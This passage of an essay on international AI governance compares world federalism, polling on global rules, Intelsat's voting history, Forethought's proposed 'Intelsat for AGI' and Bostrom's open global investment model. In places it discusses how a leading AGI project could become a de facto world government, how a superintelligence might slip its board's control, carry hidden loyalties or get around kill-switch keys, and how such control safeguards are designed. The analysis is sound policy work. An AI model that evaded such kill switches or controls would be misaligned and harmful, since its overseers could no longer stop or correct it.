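World federalists would give everyone a vote on such rules, but this would require a real common government. The World Federalist Movement set out its goal in the Montreux Declaration of August 1947, while diplomats were still discussing the Baruch Plan. The declaration called for a world federal government open to all nations, with its own revenue and laws that applied directly to individuals. Members would keep only the forces they needed for internal policing, and the federation would have its own. It would also own and control atomic development and "other scientific discoveries capable of mass destruction".

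The declaration is older than the field of AI, but those last words would clearly cover a system that could design a biological weapon. The call for disarmament also addresses a problem that the other plans don't, since no member would have an army large enough to keep inspectors out of a laboratory. But disarmament also makes the goal remote, because the countries with the most to protect would have to disarm first or trust one another to disarm together. The atomic talks broke down over this issue.

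In its practical campaigns, the movement asks for much less. It led the coalition of citizens' groups that pressed for the International Criminal Court, which opened in 2002. It also supports a United Nations parliamentary assembly, which could begin as an advisory body. Many federalists want a conference to review the United Nations Charter. An advisory assembly could question officials about AI and might make their work more legitimate, but it could not stop a training run.

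The International Criminal Court is a more useful precedent because it tries individuals, who are easier to deter than states. Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that states might extend the idea of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately pursue superintelligence. But the court has no police, and neither the United States nor China is a member.

A person can support all these reforms without wanting a world federation, and the reforms would not automatically lead to one. Two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must ratify any change to the Charter, so the United States, China and Russia would each have to consent to a federation that would disarm them.

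### What people tell pollsters

International rules on AI are popular in general terms. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 76 percent expected international laws and regulation for AI, compared with 69 percent who expected regulation by national governments. But respondents could have had in mind anything from a labelling standard to the air strikes in the draft treaty.

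People differ much more over who should be in charge. In *How People Around the World View AI*, the Pew Research Center (2025) asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries whether they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. In the median country, 53 percent trusted the EU, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. This supports Bayer's choice of founder and weakens the case for plans led by Washington, or by Washington and Beijing together. But trust doesn't give the EU any chips to withhold, and the United States and China are the governments that could stop a race.

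Poll questions about a world authority have mostly concerned global risks in general. In 2017 the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation polled about 8,000 people in eight countries, including the United States, China and India. Roughly 70 percent favoured a new supranational organisation that could make enforceable decisions on global risks, and nearly 60 percent said their country should be willing to give up some sovereignty for it.

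In *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli (2024) surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries, varying the description of a world government that respondents saw. Support was higher when the government was described as democratic and limited to global problems. A majority favoured this kind of government in nearly every country, with the United States the main exception.

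These answers make it hard to claim that the public would never accept a binding authority. They are much weaker evidence that voters would accept a specific one after opponents had campaigned against its foreign inspectors, its taxes and the loss of a lead over a rival. In 2005, French and Dutch voters rejected the text of the EU's proposed constitution, although most of them approved of the EU.

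## Jointly owned AGI projects and the risk of an unchecked centre

States could also build a powerful technology together, instead of only limiting what each of them does with it. The institution they set up would then hold the power it was supposed to govern. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed such an institution for atomic energy, but governments never created it. Governments did jointly build the first worldwide network of communications satellites, through the organisation Intelsat.

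### A satellite network with one dominant owner

The United States could have built the Intelsat network alone. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a study by the AI research group Forethought, gives several reasons why it didn't. The American government wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and it expected that a system built by the telephone company AT&T would serve only rich countries. It negotiated with a small group of allies in Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia, and they signed an interim agreement in August 1964.

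Members paid for the satellites and owned them in proportion to what they paid. Each member's votes depended on its expected use of them, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1 percent initially and at least 50.5 percent thereafter, but these figures are slightly inconsistent. The founders' shares shrank proportionally as newcomers joined, and newcomers could together hold at most 17 percent, so the American share could never fall below 83 percent of its starting value. A starting share of 60.1 percent would give a minimum of 49.9 percent, while 61 percent would give 50.6 percent, so the starting share was probably 61 percent. The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone, provided enough other members attended to form a quorum.

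The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) required fourteen kinds of decision to have votes worth at least 12.5 points more than those of the largest member, the United States. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 points between them, so the United States also needed the support of some European members. If members were still deadlocked after sixty days over certain budgets, contracts or launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points, and the United States could go ahead with just those three allies. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

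The allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. They were due to be replaced by January 1970 but stayed in force until February 1973, when the new terms took effect. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) capped each board member's share of the votes at 40 percent and divided any excess equally among the other members. Comsat, the American company that had managed the system from the start, lost that role by 1979. American negotiators had expected to lose influence as other countries caught up. They accepted this because they cared most about the early years, when the members would choose the type of satellite.

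The United States was less generous with rockets. According to ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1*, it refused to launch a French-German satellite, Symphonie, unless the owners promised not to compete. In July 1973 ten European countries approved a rocket of their own, Ariane. ArianeGroup builds Ariane rockets and has reason to like this story, but the story illustrates an important check on Intelsat's largest member, which was that partners who disliked its behaviour could build a substitute, given time and money.

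Intelsat eventually had many substitutes. *Telecommunications* (2004), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, recounts that the United States began to encourage private competitors in the mid-1980s and that undersea fibre-optic cables took some of the traffic. Intelsat's decision-makers came to think that an intergovernmental body was too slow for this market. In July 2001, when Intelsat had 148 member countries, it transferred its satellites to a private company.

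Intelsat was a voluntary coalition throughout. Any member could leave on three months' notice, and a member that left could still make telephone calls.

### The same design for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" with nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group so that China can join more easily later.

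The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and eventually superintelligence, with training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty in the paper's appendix sets the threshold at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft. To train a model above that threshold, a member would need the project's approval and would have to show that the model could not do much to automate AI research.

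Countries that stayed out but observed the same limit would be "in good standing". They could buy access to the project's models, trade in AI products and receive some of the profits. They would also get a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that neither joined nor observed the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. Forethought calls the work unfinished and doesn't plan to continue it, but it is still useful because it is much more specific than most proposals for a joint project.

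| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, 1973 | Intelsat for AGI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest member's vote | About 61%, never below half | At most 40% | At least 52% |
| Who does the work | Comsat manages, other firms build | Comsat until 1979, then Intelsat's own management | One or more AI companies |
| Major decisions | The largest member's votes plus 12.5 points | Four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors | Two-thirds of the votes, and in one version two-thirds of the founders |
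| Leaving | 3 months' notice | 3 months' notice | No clause |
| New terms due | 1970 | No date | Five years after AGI, or 2045 if sooner |

The missing withdrawal clause may be an oversight in a plain-English draft. But under the Vienna Convention, countries normally can't withdraw from a treaty that doesn't provide for it, so the AGI project as written would be harder to leave than the satellite network.

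### Counting the votes

The United States would hold 52 percent of the project's equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them. The plan reserves 10 percent for countries in good standing and offers the remaining 23 percent for sale to other countries and companies. Votes are proportional to equity. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need a two-thirds majority. They include when to deploy a model or release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), what values to build into it, and how to amend the treaty.

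If every share carried a vote, all nine founders together would have 67 percent, barely above two-thirds. The United States would need nearly all the other founders, or some later members in their place. But companies' shares carry no votes, and the plan doesn't say clearly whether the reserved 10 percent does. If shares without votes drop out of the count, the American position becomes much stronger:

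| Shares that carry votes | Total counted | US share of the vote | All founders' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of them | 100 | 52% | 67% |
| All except the reserved 10 | 90 | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| All except the 23 for sale, which companies buy | 77 | 67.5% | 87% |
| Only the founders' | 67 | 77.6% | 100% |

In the last two cases, the United States could make every major decision by itself, including amending the treaty or dropping the rule that the AI must not be loyal to any single country. This could happen even if companies did not buy much. If the reserved shares carry no votes, the United States would hold two-thirds of the votes alone unless countries bought more than 11 of the 23 points on sale. Because the project would sell the 23 points in stages, the United States might also start with this control, while the most important early choices were still open.

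A second requirement in the paper's summary would prevent this. Two-thirds of the founding members, six of the nine, would also have to agree to a major decision, so any four founders could block it. That would give the allies a real veto, but the draft treaty omits the rule. Without it, the allies may have paid for 15 percent of a project that one government controls.

Intelsat's 1964 formula would also work. Major decisions required the largest member's share of the vote plus a fixed number of points, so that member could never make them alone, however large its share became.

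A veto over major decisions would still leave many others to the American majority. Decisions about staff, budgets and the order in which to develop new abilities might count as ordinary, and a series of them could settle a major question before it reached a vote. Forethought accepts this tradeoff to get the United States to join and to allow quick action.

### From project to world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what happens if the project succeeds. It argues that the first organisation to build AGI might become a world government in practice, without anyone having planned one. It would have to be able to do things like automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. Forethought calls these examples speculative. The argument needs roughly four premises:

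- Speed: the project moves from AGI to superintelligence before rivals can catch up or intervene.
- Scale: progress continues far enough to give it overwhelming power.
- Concentration: it can do this without relying on anyone outside the project.
- Control: the AI does what the project's governing board wants.

The speed of AI progress determines how much a lead matters. Suppose the project is six months ahead, and the amount of research that AI systems can do doubles every eight months. The project then has 1.7 times the research capacity of its nearest rival, which is useful but far from enough to dominate the world. If the amount doubles every month, the same lead gives it 64 times as much. Forethought says that nobody knows how fast progress would be after AGI, but that the evidence can't rule out a very fast rise. That is a fair reason to plan for one, though it is far from proof that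 one will happen.

The scale premise is probably the hardest to satisfy quickly, because even a brilliant AI would need some time to turn ideas into power. An army of robots requires metals, factories and electricity. Software can break into computers and influence people much sooner, so the danger could arise before the factories are built. But the other nuclear powers would still have their missiles, and a project trying to rule them would have to disable those missiles or persuade their owners not to use them.

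The concentration of power depends partly on which countries belong to the project. If the United States built AGI alone, the Netherlands could refuse to sell it chip-making machines, and other countries could threaten sanctions or war unless they got access to the model. Forethought points out that a consortium would be less exposed to such threats, because it would have more military power and could contain most of the supply chain. So a joint project is less likely than a national one to become a dictatorship, but more likely to become a world government. The allies would trade their leverage as outside suppliers for leverage as members, which is a good trade for them only if their votes and other powers inside the project are effective.

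The control premise depends on engineers being able to make a superintelligence obey anyone, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. If they fail, the project will have created a danger that its board cannot control. Even if they succeed, the AI might obey someone other than the board, since the contracted company's staff would train it and American soldiers could enter half the data centres. A governor from New Zealand would have to trust other people's tests for hidden loyalties in the model.

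If these four premises were independent and each had an even chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be one in sixteen. The even odds are only an illustration, and the premises aren't independent, since a very fast rise would leave outsiders less time to interfere and make a large gap more likely. Still, a chance near one in sixteen should affect how governments design the project.

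If all the premises held, the legal right to leave would hardly matter. A member that withdrew would live beside a project that could defeat it in any conflict and supply or withhold most of what its economy needed, so the union would be permanent in practice. It would also have no outside rivals, the condition under which Kant feared a soulless despotism. An ordinary federation has courts and elections to restrain its centre, but this project would have only a board of governors and a table of shares that its founders drew up for developing software.

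### Who would be represented

The nine founders have a combined population of about 760 million, roughly 9 percent of humanity. Forethought defends this narrow membership by arguing that most of the benefit of wider representation comes from avoiding a dictator. It counts the people represented in powers of ten. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens is an increase of eight powers of ten, and moving from hundreds of millions to all eight billion people adds only about one more.

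That argument works if the main concern is whether the people in charge hold a reasonable variety of moral views, but much less well if the concern is whether they will treat outsiders fairly. A government of 760 million people could agree on almost everything and still neglect the other seven billion, who could not vote it out.

Forethought also thinks that global democracy might raise the risk of authoritarian rule. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of respondents approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the project. Even 31 percent is not very reassuring for a coalition in which one member holds most of the votes.

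Forethought would fix each country's voting weight in advance, because if votes followed population, a country could gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens, or by raising children with artificial wombs and robots. But fixed weights stay the same even when there is a good reason to change them, and Forethought admits that they could eventually become very disproportionate. This is one more reason to make the first arrangement temporary.

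### Restraining the project

Intelsat's interim terms worked well because the junior members gained bargaining power over time. By the early 1970s European countries were building satellites, and the United States needed their continued cooperation. In an AGI project, the centre might gain power instead. Forethought acknowledges that the United States would be less willing to trade later influence for early control if it expected its dominance to grow.

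The proposed deadline is therefore probably too late. It allows the interim terms to run for up to five years after AGI, when the other members might have nothing left to bargain with. They would do better to negotiate the permanent terms before the project reached AGI, while it still needed their chips, money and researchers. The draft also has no provision for a missed deadline. Under Intelsat's rule, the interim terms would continue, so the member that liked them best would gain by stalling.

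The plan itself divides control rather than leaving this to a future negotiation. It puts half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries, much as the consultants of 1946 wanted to spread atomic plants among countries. The leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to "kill switches" that could shut down the data centres.

The plan doesn't say how many leaders must agree to use the switches. If each of nine leaders could act alone, and each had a 1 percent chance per year of doing so by mistake or for leverage in another dispute, the project would have about a 9 percent chance of being stopped each year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests a more careful version in which several countries hold secret keys and regularly send signed messages to the data centres,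 which keep running only while enough messages arrive. If nine countries held keys and the machines needed four messages, any six countries could stop the machines by withholding their messages, but no smaller group could.

Forethought would also encrypt the model's weights, give each founder a part, and require two-thirds of the founders to agree before anyone could decrypt them. This would prevent one member from quietly copying a stored model. It gives less protection while the model is in use, because ordinary chips need the decrypted weights to run it. A host government might seize a data centre then, or have its engineers disconnect the kill switch first. Forethought proposes the scheme only "if technically feasible", and designers would have to meet that condition before the allies relied on the scheme.

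These technical measures are still the best of the safeguards, since they can work before the project has an overwhelming advantage. After that, a superintelligence might find a way around the keys or replace the locked chips with its own.

Outsiders would depend mostly on promises. Half of the 10 percent of equity reserved for them would be divided equally among countries, and half according to population. If every country qualified, India would receive about 0.9 percent of the equity. If the project paid out $1 trillion a year, India would get about $9 billion, or $6 per person. The American government, which unlike India would have paid for its shares, would get $520 billion, or about $1,500 per person. Since $6 per person a year is a weak reason to give up frontier AI, the project would have to persuade India mainly by threatening it with the loss of all AI-related trade.

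Intelsat's later history shows how such promises can fail. When it became a company, its member states kept a small organisation, ITSO, to make sure it went on serving every country without discrimination. The company was supposed to pay for this supervision, but according to ITSO's *Chairman Document Combining All Terms of Reference* (2025), it paid much less than it owed. ITSO went to arbitration in late 2019, but the company's bankruptcy proceedings prevented a final ruling. This is ITSO's account, and the company's might differ. Even so, 149 governments with a signed contract had trouble getting an ordinary satellite company to fund its own supervisor.

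A promise not to violate other countries' sovereignty would be even harder to enforce. If the project became as powerful as Forethought fears, the chance that anyone could still punish it (s in the earlier condition for deterrence, q × s × F ≥ g) would be close to zero. Outsiders would therefore have reason to prefer something they could hold before then, such as some of the keys. Forethought is understandably reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power, but those governments include the ones most likely to attack a project that frightened them.

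### Shareholders in place of governments

Bostrom would rather let citizens, pension funds and governments around the world, including those of rival powers, buy shares in the companies that build AGI. In this "open global investment" model, one or more companies would develop AGI under the laws of a host country, probably the United States. The host would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose confiscatory taxes on them. Bostrom proposes this for the years before superintelligence and doesn't claim it is ideal.

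Wide international ownership of AI companies is attractive mainly because much of it already exists. Several leading AI developers and their suppliers sell shares to the public, so nobody has to negotiate a treaty or find government money for a new organisation. Wide ownership would also give influential people in many countries a reason to protect the companies, and might make rival governments a little less desperate to win a race.

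Bostrom also argues that American law protects property better than it protects treaties. Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, and the other parties then have no remedy in American courts. In 1946, Congress passed a law that ended atomic cooperation with Britain, although Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in writing that it would continue after the war. By contrast, shareholders, including foreign ones, can sue under the Constitution's Fifth Amendment, which requires fair compensation when the government takes property.

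One of Bostrom's own examples weakens this point. In 1877 the United States broke a treaty by taking the Black Hills from the Sioux. The Supreme Court did not award compensation until 1980, and the Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. Foreign investors in a seized AGI company might also win compensation in court, but if the company had been about to build superintelligence, money would not replace the main value of their shares, which was a say in what the company did.

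*Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025) summarises other objections and Bostrom's replies. Critics doubt that even the American government could credibly promise to leave such a company alone. Bostrom answers that investors still buy American bonds, so they must expect the government to keep its financial commitments. But defaulting on bonds makes it harder for a government to borrow, which may not matter to a government that has seized a superintelligence. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objects that the plan would enrich the founders and early investors of companies that have increased the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom replies that it would be wrong to punish them retroactively for following existing rules, and that governments could still tax very large gains more heavily.

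Bostrom compares the plan's fairness with that of an American government project, which would exclude about 96 percent of humanity. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient is about 0.96 for the national project, even if all Americans share equally, and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and the comparison leaves out a project like Forethought's, which would reserve something for countries whose citizens own no shares.

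Owning shares is also different from having control. Bostrom suggests several classes of share, some with one vote each and others with a thousand, and would ideally spread both profits and votes widely. A less idealistic company could sell a million one-vote shares around the world and give its founders a thousand shares with a thousand votes each. The founders would then have half the votes but only about 0.1 percent of the profits.

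Bostrom and Forethought disagree most about what a government would do as AGI approached. Forethought expects the host government to take over a private project, probably in haste and without consulting its allies. If it didn't, the AI might obey the company's chief executive. Bostrom thinks the company and the government could check each other, but concedes that they might have to work together unusually closely if progress were very rapid. Foreign shareholders would then have little influence over either. The case for wide shareholding is therefore stronger if AGI arrives gradually and its owners have time to vote and go to court.

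The two plans can share some safeguards. Bostrom would also consider placing data centres abroad and giving foreign governments keys that could switch off those in the United States. A company could install such keys without a treaty, as long as the American government allowed it. That permission would be hard to get, since the government might regard the data centres on its soil as vital to its defence.
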